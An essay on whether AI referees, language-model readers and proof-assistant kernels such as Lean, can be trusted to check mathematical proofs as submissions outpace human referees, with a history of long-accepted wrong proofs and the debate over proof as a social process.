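# Trusting AI referees where human verifiers cannot keep up

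## What a referee checks, and why human checking is falling behind

An AI referee is any arrangement in which software, rather than a human expert, decides whether a piece of technical work is correct. Mathematics is a good place to examine the idea because a mathematical claim rests on a written argument, which a trained reader can in principle check at a desk. In 2026 AI systems began producing such arguments in bulk (OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on one day in October), but trained readers are scarce. Conference organisers have started handing part of the checking to software. The software's approval may give people good grounds for believing the work, but it may also lead them to stop looking for errors that the software missed.

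### From submission to publication

A proof is an argument that derives a theorem from statements mathematicians already accept. A formal proof traces every inference back to the axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematics, but hardly anyone publishes proofs like that. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023), a number theorist and journal editor, describes a published proof as a convincing argument that somebody could perhaps turn into a formal one. Authors leave out routine steps and cite earlier papers instead of repeating their reasoning.

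Suppose an author posts such a proof on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers before any journal has judged them, and then submits it to a good journal. An editor looks at it and rejects it if it is hopeless. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals. One editor rejected 70 or 80 per cent of submissions at this stage, and another rejected about 5 per cent. Top journals then ask a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the result, if true, is important enough. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes.

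The paper goes to a technical referee only after a favourable quick opinion. There is usually just one technical referee, often someone younger, who has to find out whether the proof works. The referee's report lists typos, sometimes pages of them, and any steps the referee could not follow, and gives a verdict. The author responds, perhaps over two or three rounds, and the editor accepts or rejects the paper. At some journals, 80 to 90 per cent of papers with a favourable quick opinion are accepted, so the main question left at this stage is whether the proof is right.

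A technical referee spends eight to ten hours on a job on average, according to *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), which draws on the same interviews. Referees mostly look for the main structure of the argument and then for the places where they expect trouble, rather than reading line by line. One would open a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely and believed the second part because it was plausible. Referees also read known authors less suspiciously than unknown ones. The editors all put the main responsibility for correctness on the author, and they wanted confidence from a referee that the result was probably true.

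### Gaps and false theorems

Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a paper. Far more often they find a gap, which is a step that the proof does not justify as written. The theorem may still be true, and if the missing material is routine, the author can fix the gap by adding a paragraph.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives a small example from its author's own work. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written sixty pages arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) can consist of nine different perfect squares. One step required that certain expressions never take a square value, but the manuscript showed only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is weaker. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The manuscript therefore does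 not prove the theorem, though the theorem may well be true.

Some gaps in proofs can be fixed. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and questions from a referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap in it. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof a year later.

A false theorem is a published statement that is untrue, so its proof cannot be repaired. A lemma (a supporting result inside a proof) can also be false. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced that the gap between neighbouring primes can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the average gap. Experts believed them, although the proofs of some technical lemmas were only sketched. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then extended the method and deduced that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16, which seemed too good to be true. They traced the problem to one lemma and found a counterexample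 to it, so adding detail to its proof could not have helped. Goldston and Yildirim later proved the theorem another way, working with János Pintz.

A referee who reports a gap has not shown that the theorem is false, and may be unable to show anything. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that neither of them believed, but they could not find the mistake.

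### Five jobs under one name

Journals use the word "refereeing" for several tasks at once. Fukui separates five:

1. Correctness: is the argument free of gaps?
2. Fidelity: does the paper prove what it says it proves, and do the theorems mean what the introduction claims?
3. Significance: is the result new, and does it matter?
4. Understanding: can other mathematicians read the work, check it and use it?
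5. Credit: who gets the jobs, grants and prizes that follow from publication?

Whether to trust an AI referee depends mostly on how well it checks correctness and fidelity, meaning whether a paper's argument is valid and whether it proves what the paper claims. A valid argument may still prove something weaker than the title suggests, or something subtly different, because a definition does not mean what readers will assume.

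The other three jobs matter here mainly because they make a paper's acceptance or rejection weaker evidence of whether it is correct than outsiders might suppose. One editor told Greiffenhagen that most rejected papers are turned down because they aren't interesting enough, not because they contain mistakes. A journal that rejects 90 per cent of submissions may therefore be very selective about importance but quite ordinary at catching errors.

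### More papers, the same readers

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026, when staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog. Boboris names AI tools as one cause. As a stopgap, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. The limit doesn't apply to co-authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

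Those figures cover every subject on arXiv, and many of the papers contain no proofs. A closer measure is the number of submissions to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, and it changed the rules partly to keep the number down. The deadline was 2 November 2026, and STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers.

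The committee has 99 members. Mathematics editors report that one careful reading of a paper takes about nine hours. At that rate, reading every paper once would take about 15,000 hours, or 150 hours per member, which is nearly four working weeks. Members can pass papers to outside reviewers, so their actual load is lighter. But those reviewers largely come from the same field, where two other conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50 and 66 per cent over the same year.

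Nine hours is also the ordinary case, and some papers take much longer. A top journal asked Granville to referee a 104-page paper that built on several hundred further pages, all published within the previous five years. It took weeks, even though Granville knew the field and trusted the authors enough not to check every detail. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees remembered spending about six weeks refereeing a single paper and doing nothing else. Another thought that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details, and a journal cannot quickly hire more people with that expertise. The shortage of referees is older than AI, since the quick opinion dates from the early 2000s, when the number of papers had outgrown the number of experts willing to write full reports.

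Machine-written proofs may also be harder to check page for page. In 2026 a team of mathematicians called First Proof asked AI systems to prove ten lemmas from unpublished papers. OpenAI's model appeared to get five right and Google's six, but the wrong answers were hard to catch. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cited a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or made the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a team member, said that no human who knew what the words meant would make such errors.

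That weakens the shortcuts that make human refereeing manageable. A referee who goes straight to page 37 is guessing where a human author would have gone wrong. An author's good track record is weaker evidence when the author did not write the argument and may not understand it. Editors also cannot simply reject everything a machine wrote, because some of it is good. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and comparable to papers at the major conferences is becoming more frequent.

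### Two kinds of AI referee

Software can do the checking in two different ways. An AI reader is a language model that reads a proof or paper in ordinary prose and reports errors or approves it. Conferences already use them. STOC offered authors an optional automated review for its 2026 edition, and AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, provides an AI-generated review of every 2027 submission, focused on factual correctness. Reviewers for STOC 2027 may use language models to help validate proofs, though the committee wants the models to support their judgement, not replace it. An AI reader needs only the paper from the author, and it can comment on any of Fukui's five jobs. Its report is an opinion, which can miss real errors or report false ones.

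The other kind of AI referee relies on a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step of a proof written as code. People or AI systems first have to translate the theorem and its proof, including the definitions, into that code, which is called formalisation. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects the result. According to Fukui, the kernel does all of the correctness job and part of the fidelity job. It establishes that the code proves a particular statement, but people must still decide whether that is the statement the paper claims. The kernel does not help assess significance, understanding or credit. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed this kind of check within about a day, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers.

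Fukui's work on magic squares is a smaller example of what the kernel contributes. A journal reviewer had declined to look for the error and suggested formalising the argument in Lean instead. Lean never identified a mistake, but it would not accept the final step until Fukui wrote the missing claim as an explicit hypothesis. Seeing the claim stated separately, Fukui could tell that the manuscript contained no proof of it.

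### What would count as reliable

Two numbers describe how well a referee of any kind performs. The detection rate is the share of wrong proofs that the referee flags as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct proofs that the referee flags as wrong. Take 100 papers, of which 10 have wrong proofs, and an invented referee with these results:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
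| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The referee flags 8 of the 10 wrong papers, a detection rate of 80 per cent, and 9 of the 90 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. Either rate means little alone, since a referee who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Somebody who wants to build on an approved paper cares about the share of approved papers that are wrong, which is 2 out of 83, or about 2.4 per cent. Human experts still have to look at the 17 flagged papers, 9 of which are fine.

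Filling in such a table for human referees is hard, because it requires papers whose correctness somebody has established by other means. Fukui cites work by Löwe showing that measures of agreement between referees cannot show whether they judge correctness reliably.

Oversight of technical work is reliable when the overseer can bound the chance that accepted work is wrong without relying on the author's word, and can learn of failures. The overseer may be an editor, a committee or a reader who wants to use the result.

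Human refereeing meets this standard only in part. Nobody attaches a number to a referee's approval; Greiffenhagen heard that it "adds a bit of certainty". The referee is a separate person with separate knowledge, which helps a good deal, but relies on the author's reputation for confidence in any part they read lightly. Human practice is better at discovering its failures, at least in papers that people use. According to Granville, errors in big results usually surface when another researcher applies the result and deduces something wrong or implausible, as happened with the primes 16 apart. Papers that nobody builds on don't get this test, and they will make up more of the literature if submissions keep doubling while the number of readers does not.

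## Wrong proofs that stayed accepted for years

Mathematicians have accepted wrong proofs of well-known theorems for ten years or more, and occasionally for over fifty. Someone eventually showed that each proof was wrong, so researchers can study why earlier readers missed the error.

### Kempe's colour swaps

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border never have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the proof was wrong. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (2002) works through Kempe's argument case by case and needs no mathematics beyond colouring.

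Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe removes one such country, X, and assumes that the remaining countries already have a correct colouring in red, blue, green and yellow. He then puts X back. If its neighbours use only three colours, X can have the fourth. If they use all four, he has to recolour some of them to free a colour for X.

To do this he picks two colours, say red and green. He starts at a red country and collects every red or green country he can reach from it without crossing a blue or yellow one. Then he swaps red and green throughout this region. The colouring is still correct, because every country bordering the region is blue or yellow.

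Kempe's argument is correct when X has four neighbours. Call them A, B, C and D in order around X, and suppose they are coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If A and C are in separate red-green regions, Kempe swaps the colours in A's region. A turns green, and X can be red. If A and C are in the same red-green region, that region and X form a ring with B on one side and D on the other. No blue-yellow region can cross the ring, so Kempe can swap the colours in B's blue-yellow region without affecting D. B turns yellow, and X can be blue.

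With five neighbours, two of them share a colour. In the hard case, a chain of red and yellow countries links A to C, and a chain of red and green countries links A to D. The red-yellow chain and X form a ring that separates B from D and E. The red-green chain and X form another ring, which separates E from B and C. Kempe therefore made two swaps at once, blue with green in B's region and blue with yellow in E's region:

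| Neighbour of X | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | red | blue | yellow | green | blue |
| After | red | green | yellow | green | yellow |

No neighbour is blue any more, so X can be blue.

Either swap is harmless on its own, but the two regions can touch. Suppose a green country in B's region borders a yellow country in E's region. The blue-green swap turns the green country blue, and the blue-yellow swap turns the yellow country blue, so two neighbouring countries end up blue. Heawood drew a map on which this happens. Making the swaps one after the other does not help, because the blue-green swap can break the ring that kept E apart from C.

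Sipka suggests two reasons why readers missed the error in Kempe's proof for eleven years. Kempe's sixteen diagrams are all fairly simple and mostly illustrate his definitions, and none shows the argument applied to a complicated map. The rest of the paper is nearly all prose, which is well written but hard to verify. A reader who tested the double swap might also have picked one of the many maps on which it works. And because the theorem is true, nobody could refute Kempe by finding a map that needs five colours.

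Neither Kempe nor his contemporaries could repair the proof, but much of it was sound. In the same 1890 paper, Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. Theorem of the Day explains that the red-green and blue-yellow regions in that proof share no colour, so they cannot interfere with each other. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976, and later credited Kempe with most of the basic ideas.

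### How long other errors lasted

The table gives the time from when an author made a result public to when someone showed that the proof or the result was wrong.

| Result | Made public | Error shown | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little's tables of knots | 1885 | 1974 | 89 | Contained duplicates |
| Plemelj's solution of Hilbert's 21st problem | 1908 | 1989 | 81 | False |
| Dulac's theorem on limit cycles | 1923 | 1981 | 58 | New proofs in the early 1990s |
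| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929 | 19 | New proof in 1957 |
| Grunwald's theorem | 1933 | 1948 | 15 | False; corrected version in 1950 |
| Kempe's four-colour proof | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | New proof in 1976 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky on ∞-groupoids | 1989 | 1998 | 9 | False; Voevodsky agreed in 2013 |
| Voevodsky's lemma on motivic cohomology | 1993 | 1999–2000 | 6–7 | False; weaker lemma published in 2006 |
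| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 1993 | 1993 | under 1 | Repaired in 1994 |

The two examples that stayed accepted longest, Little's tables and Plemelj's result, come from *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), in which Thomas Hales argues for checking proofs by computer. Little's tables were a catalogue, and Hales says enumerations and calculations are especially prone to error. Plemelj's result was an accepted answer to one of the 23 problems David Hilbert set for twentieth-century mathematics.

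By Dehn's lemma, if a loop in three-dimensional space is the edge of a disc that crosses itself only away from the edge, then the loop is also the edge of a disc that doesn't cross itself. Max Dehn published a proof in 1910, Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in it in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957. Dulac's theorem implies that certain systems of differential equations have finitely many limit cycles, which are closed orbits that nearby orbits spiral towards or away from. Yulij Ilyashenko found a gap in Henri Dulac's proof in 1981, and he and Jean Écalle later published separate proofs.

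Grunwald's theorem is different because it was false and had a very short counterexample. Roughly, Wilhelm Grunwald claimed that if a number looks like an exact nth power in the arithmetic of remainders for nearly every prime, then it is the nth power of a fraction or whole number. George Whaples published another proof in 1942. In 1948 Shianghao Wang pointed out that the claim fails for the number 16 and eighth powers. The reason is a factorisation:

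x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)((x + 1)² + 1)((x − 1)² + 1)

For any odd prime, at least one of 2, −2 and −1 leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by that prime, so one of the four factors of x⁸ − 16 can be made divisible by it. This means 16 leaves the same remainder as an eighth power for every odd prime. But 16 is not the eighth power of any fraction, because the only real numbers whose eighth power is 16 are √2 and −√2, which are irrational. A student can check this counterexample in a few minutes, yet two published proofs of the result it disproves had been accepted.

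The Italian school of algebraic geometry, active from the 1880s to the 1930s, had problems throughout its literature. It produced deep theorems, but later mathematicians judged their foundations unsound, and some of its claims were false. For example, Francesco Severi assumed that a certain family attached to every algebraic surface had finite dimension, and David Mumford showed that for many surfaces it does not. Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject on new foundations.

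The other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983, but one part, the quasithin case, still had no full proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied one in 2004 that ran to more than 1,200 pages. According to Fukui, about a hundred authors had written the original proof in hundreds of articles, and no referee read all of it.

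### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, made two of the errors in the table. He described them in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, an essay in the summer 2014 newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, wrote a paper in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry, in which a key lemma was false. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their own work without noticing the error. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. He then proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

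Voevodsky thought wrong proofs can stay accepted for years because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it, it is hard to check, and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

The other, older error dates from 1989, when Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov claimed to have proved Alexander Grothendieck's idea connecting two kinds of mathematical object, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. (Fukui dates the paper's publication to 1991.) In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper on arXiv arguing that their main result could not be true. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the result until autumn 2013.

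Voevodsky gave different reasons for this delay. Simpson had constructed a counterexample but could not say where the original proof went wrong, so the mistake could have been in either paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky also had strong reputations by 1998. Simpson's paper created enough doubt that other researchers stopped using their result, but nobody challenged them on it.

A counterexample does not always settle a dispute. Anybody can check Wang's counterexample, but Simpson's was a long argument that experts had to trust or verify. For fifteen years the literature contained two contradictory papers, and few people had both the knowledge and the motive to work out which was wrong. Voevodsky's fear of making further mistakes led him to proof assistants.

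### Why readers missed the errors

Other mathematicians describe the same trust in well-known authors. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes one who imagined refereeing a fifty-page paper by somebody famous. The referee finds the argument plausible but isn't sure it is true, and wonders whether the doubt comes from not knowing enough. With other work waiting, the referee tends to believe the paper and leave the responsibility with the author. An editor in the same study said that almost nothing may need checking when an author is well known.

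Checking famous authors' papers less closely is a sensible way to save time if they make fewer mistakes. But other people build on those papers more often, so an error in one can do more damage. Trust can also lead people to abandon work that would have exposed a problem. *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, describes a result that two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced in 1973. James Glimm, Jaffe and Thomas Spencer had been working on the same problem, but stopped and resumed only two years later, when no proof had appeared. The three eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

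Some errors survive because the theorem is true, so nobody can deduce anything absurd from it. The flawed proofs by Kempe, Dehn and Dulac were all of true theorems, and Hales says that wrong proofs of correct statements are too common to catalogue. These errors don't harm people who only use the theorem, but they can mislead people who reuse the method, as Granville and Soundararajan did when they extended the faulty argument about gaps between primes. A true conclusion can't be the whole explanation, though, since Plemelj's result was false and still stayed accepted for 81 years.

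Hard proofs also have few competent readers. In the opinion piece *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*, Nathanson (2008) argues that most fields have only a handful of experts, and that everybody else relies on the "bosses" who declare a new result correct or incorrect. Some proofs are too long even for experts. Geist and colleagues quote Hales, who wanted to cite a fundamental theorem by Frederick Almgren but thought he would be very fortunate if he could work through its 1,728-page proof in a year.

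But Voevodsky's lemma had plenty of competent readers. They read the paper to learn from it and use it, and Greiffenhagen cites research showing that mathematicians who read this way pick out the passages that might help their own work. Deligne checked every step. His example suggests that one person who sets out to check a proof can be a better check than several seminars of people who want to apply it. Still, people do find mistakes by using a proof, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that the person who finds one is often the author.

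Experts may know things about a paper that never appear in print. One editor asked several people for quick opinions on a submission, got no replies, and later learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake. Greiffenhagen also cites Alma Steingart's historical study, which found that much of the work on finite simple groups circulated through personal contact rather than published proofs. *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013), a blog post, quotes a complaint about "gray areas" in which only the experts know which proofs are incomplete. This can harm outsiders, such as a doctoral student of one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees, whose nearly finished thesis depended on a published paper that turned out to be wrong. An AI reader with only the published papers is in the same position as that student.

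Even when somebody finds an error, the correction may not reach print. Fukui cites Joseph Grcar's finding that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields but has a very low rate of published corrections. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain (2007) accuses some journals of ignoring reports of serious errors and even obstructing corrections. That is one person's complaint, but mathematicians also have little incentive to write corrections. Checking somebody else's paper can take as long as proving something new, and it probably does less for a career.

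Later papers then inherit the error. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes a flawed paper that several other publications relied on. Some of those publications are now about 35 years old, and mathematicians must treat their main results as open again. Two survey articles, which people read to find out what is known, also refer to the flawed result.

### What referees do find

Refereeing worked much better for Wiles, whose gap was found within months. Greiffenhagen, drawing on a history by Simon Singh, says that two referees, including Nick Katz, spent a whole summer on the proof and emailed Wiles daily. Wiles could answer most of Katz's questions easily, until he came to one that he couldn't. Katz had missed the flaw when he sat through Wiles's lecture course on the proof, but found it when he had to understand each step well enough to approve it.

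Few papers are checked as closely as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Some of the world's best experts were willing to give up a summer to check it. Nathanson thinks that most papers in most refereed journals are not refereed at all. By his account, somebody reads the introduction and the statements of the results, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems fine. His only evidence is that he often finds mistakes in journal articles.

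In 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Of the 11 editors who answered a question about proofs, 6 thought that referees should check every proof in detail and 5 thought that they should check some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3 per cent of referees check correctness well. The average was 61.3 per cent among editors of top journals and 42.5 per cent among editors of middle-ranking ones. A reader of a published paper cannot tell whether its referee checked it well. The sample is tiny and the figures are guesses, but editors read referees' reports regularly.

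The same study measured how often referees agree, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always. Referees at a mathematics conference scored 0.78, and those at seven theoretical computer science conferences scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Referees for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. This suggests that mathematical judgements are more objective, but two referees who both trust a famous author will agree even if the proof is wrong.

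Many of the errors that people find can be repaired. Nathanson, a critic of the literature, reports that Daniel Gorenstein reread the papers behind the classification of finite simple groups and kept finding mistakes, but could always fix them. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew his own paper when it was already in page proofs, because he had found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Someone else proved the result two years later.

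Repairing a proof can take a lot of work. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it appeared. The new argument replaced one paragraph with thirty pages, did not become public until 1993, and took many more years to win acceptance. Some errors had still not been repaired decades later. Richard Brent's *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) lists Hans Rademacher's claimed disproof of the Riemann hypothesis as a case where Rademacher admitted the error and nobody had found a correct proof of the claim.

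### Errors nobody has found

These cases cannot show how long errors last on average, because they include only errors that somebody discovered. The table leaves out errors that are still undiscovered, which makes typical survival times look too short. But writers collect striking examples, and long-lived errors are more striking. That makes survival times look too long, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

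The cases also can't be used to calculate how often human referees catch wrong proofs, because the number that remain undetected is unknown. Hales repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time". Greiffenhagen cites a similar remark, made partly in jest, by a past editor of the same publication.

Lamport's *Errors in Proofs* (2019) comes closer to measuring how often published papers contain errors. The algebraist George Bergman wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers papers that have already been published, and he read the papers carefully. By Lamport's count, 28 of the reviews (a third) report an error, meaning a false statement in a proof or result that the author believed to be correct. In 11 of those 28 (13 per cent of all 84), a result itself was wrong. Lamport had been telling audiences that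 a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, and he wrote the note partly to correct that claim.

The other 17 papers may have had true theorems with faulty proofs, though the reviews do not show that anybody repaired the proofs. Errors also spread between papers. Of the first 51 papers that Bergman reviewed, 8 had incorrect results, 2 of them because they relied on other papers in which he had already found errors.

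Lamport warns against applying these figures to all of mathematics. The papers come from one reviewer's speciality, ring theory, and Lamport had to judge from the reviews whether each mistake was an error or just a typo. He classified the first 51 twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, although he settled one borderline case so that the totals would match. Bergman may also have missed some errors, so the true share among these papers could be higher than a third.

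## The debate over proof as a social process

Mathematicians build on each other's theorems even though published proofs contain errors and referees miss many of them. In 1979 three computer scientists explained this by arguing that publication is only an early step, and that a theorem becomes trustworthy because many people read, retell and use it. They concluded that proofs checked by machine could never earn the same trust. Other researchers disputed both claims, and the debate resumed in 2026, when AI systems began producing machine-checked proofs that nobody had read.

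### How a theorem comes to be believed

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, were writing about software. Some computer scientists hoped to state formally what a program should do and then derive, step by step, that the program does it. Such a derivation is called a verification. De Millo and colleagues thought the project was bound to fail, for reasons that fit into four steps:

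1. A written proof by itself adds little confidence that a theorem is true.
2. Confidence grows when other mathematicians read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it.
3. Nobody will do this with a verification, because verifications are too long and too dull.
4. Verifications therefore cannot earn the confidence that good proofs earn.

In support of step 1, they describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's work, but neither could. Opinion shifted toward the Americans only when a third group produced another proof that agreed with their result.

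Step 2 works like a series of filters. A mathematician tells colleagues about a proof and reconsiders it if they are unimpressed. If they like it, the mathematician circulates a draft, which then goes to referees and later to a wider audience. Readers who believe the proof put it in their own terms, which often leads to new proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen for the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and over fifty were known by 1979. Other people use the theorem inside larger proofs, and their confidence grows if no contradiction appears. Some apply it in another field. Hardly anyone understood forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in set theory in 1964, until later researchers connected it with more familiar ideas.

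These activities do test a theorem, some much better than others. A new proof by a different route is unlikely to repeat the old mistake, and a generalisation may have an absurd consequence, as Granville and Soundararajan found with their primes 16 apart. But people who restate a result because they trust its author barely test it. Voevodsky's false lemma went unnoticed through several seminars and years of applications.

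For step 3, De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". They argue that nobody would retell those lines to a friend. Mathematicians read each other's proofs partly to borrow from them, but a verification may be useless even for a program that differs by one line. Without readers no community can form, so people must believe a verification "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

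They also predicted that the programmer would never really see the word "VERIFIED", because every large program has faults. This was wrong as a forecast about formal checking in general, since proof assistants have now verified complete proofs of very hard theorems, including the four-colour theorem in 2005. Formal mathematics also has a community that reviews and reuses the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, the shared library for Lean. Step 3 does fit the enormous machine-written proofs of 2026, which hardly anyone will read in full.

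Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. It follows only if reading and reuse are the only ways to earn confidence, but De Millo and colleagues themselves note that people trust the equations for stress in materials because they see bridges standing. A proof checker could also earn trust from its record if people kept testing its verdicts and the verdicts kept turning out right.

Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal. He thought the three had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions about verification, partly because they argued against its most naive supporters, of whom he conceded there were quite a few.

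### Fetzer's different objection

De Millo and colleagues would have less to object to if verifications became short and interesting, but the philosopher James Fetzer raised a problem that would remain. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but cannot prove things about a program in the same way because it has physical effects. A proof that a sorting method works does not establish that a particular computer will sort a list correctly, since a chip may be faulty. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused Fetzer of distorting the field by treating an absolute guarantee as its purpose.

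Fetzer's point has a counterpart in mathematics, even though a theorem doesn't depend on hardware that can fail. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, ask how a machine could check that a formal statement S matches an ordinary mathematical question Q. A formal check needs two formal objects, so somebody has to write a formal version of Q, called S′. But then somebody has to check that S′ matches Q. The process can end only when a person judges that a formal statement means what mathematicians have in mind.

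Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no machine can do this job, even in principle. Their argument shows that a formal derivation cannot do it, but it doesn't rule out a language model that compares the code with the prose and gives an opinion, as a human expert would. The value of such an opinion depends on how often the model is right, which their argument cannot establish.

### Where reliability comes from

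The same issues came up in mathematics after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, describes the proof as one that a human cannot check. According to the traditional view, a reader can survey a proof, which means following the whole argument and seeing that it works. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof was different. As Fukui summarises him, accepting it let an empirical element into mathematics, because belief in the theorem now rested partly on a machine having run properly, much as belief in a measurement rests on an instrument.

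Critics replied that ordinary proofs rest on evidence of this kind too. Anyone doing a long calculation by hand relies on memory and on not having miscopied a digit. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly followed David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof. If the critics are right, neither people nor computers offer certainty, though they tend to make different errors.

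Jaffe and Quinn give more importance to the written proof. In *Theoretical mathematics* they compare its role to that of experiments in physics. They say papers in the main refereed journals are "nearly always sound", so mathematicians can use them without rechecking everything. They argue that even a few serious errors would force people to spend far more time checking. This argument is relevant to AI-written papers, although Jaffe and Quinn were worried about human authors who announced theorems without complete proofs. Their description of the journals seems generous compared with Bergman's reviews, in which 13 per cent of papers had an incorrect result, but those reviews covered only one speciality.

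They also argued that once somebody has claimed full credit for a theorem, nobody else gains much by supplying the missing proof, so research in the area may stop. They wanted authors to label unproved claims as conjectures, and a major share of the credit to go to whoever proved them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives a personal example. After leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, but never wrote out the proof. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

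One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston. They said his theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces had become a roadblock because he never fully published the proof. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, replied that the reliability of mathematics "does not primarily come from mathematicians formally checking formal arguments" but from people thinking carefully and critically about ideas. He thought people were good at sensing where an argument might be weak, even though they were poor at checking every formal detail. As a graduate student, he learned that some published theorems were generally known to be false, and that he could find out which results were reliable by asking people. He also thought the quarrel over the four-colour proof came from mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with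 doubts about the proof's correctness.

Thurston pointed out that experts believed Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the theorem, but Katz found a gap in the proof while refereeing it. Sensing that an argument is basically right is a different skill from finding the step that fails, and evaluating Wiles's proof required both.

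Thurston's own career shows how other mathematicians can fail to absorb a proof. He proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could explain them, and his papers assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years students were being warned off the subject, and by 1994 he thought few people understood it as well as specialists once had. He shared his later work on three-dimensional spaces differently, sending notes to about 1,200 people. Many of them ran seminars on the notes, and he heard that a single section could take a seminar three weeks to work out.

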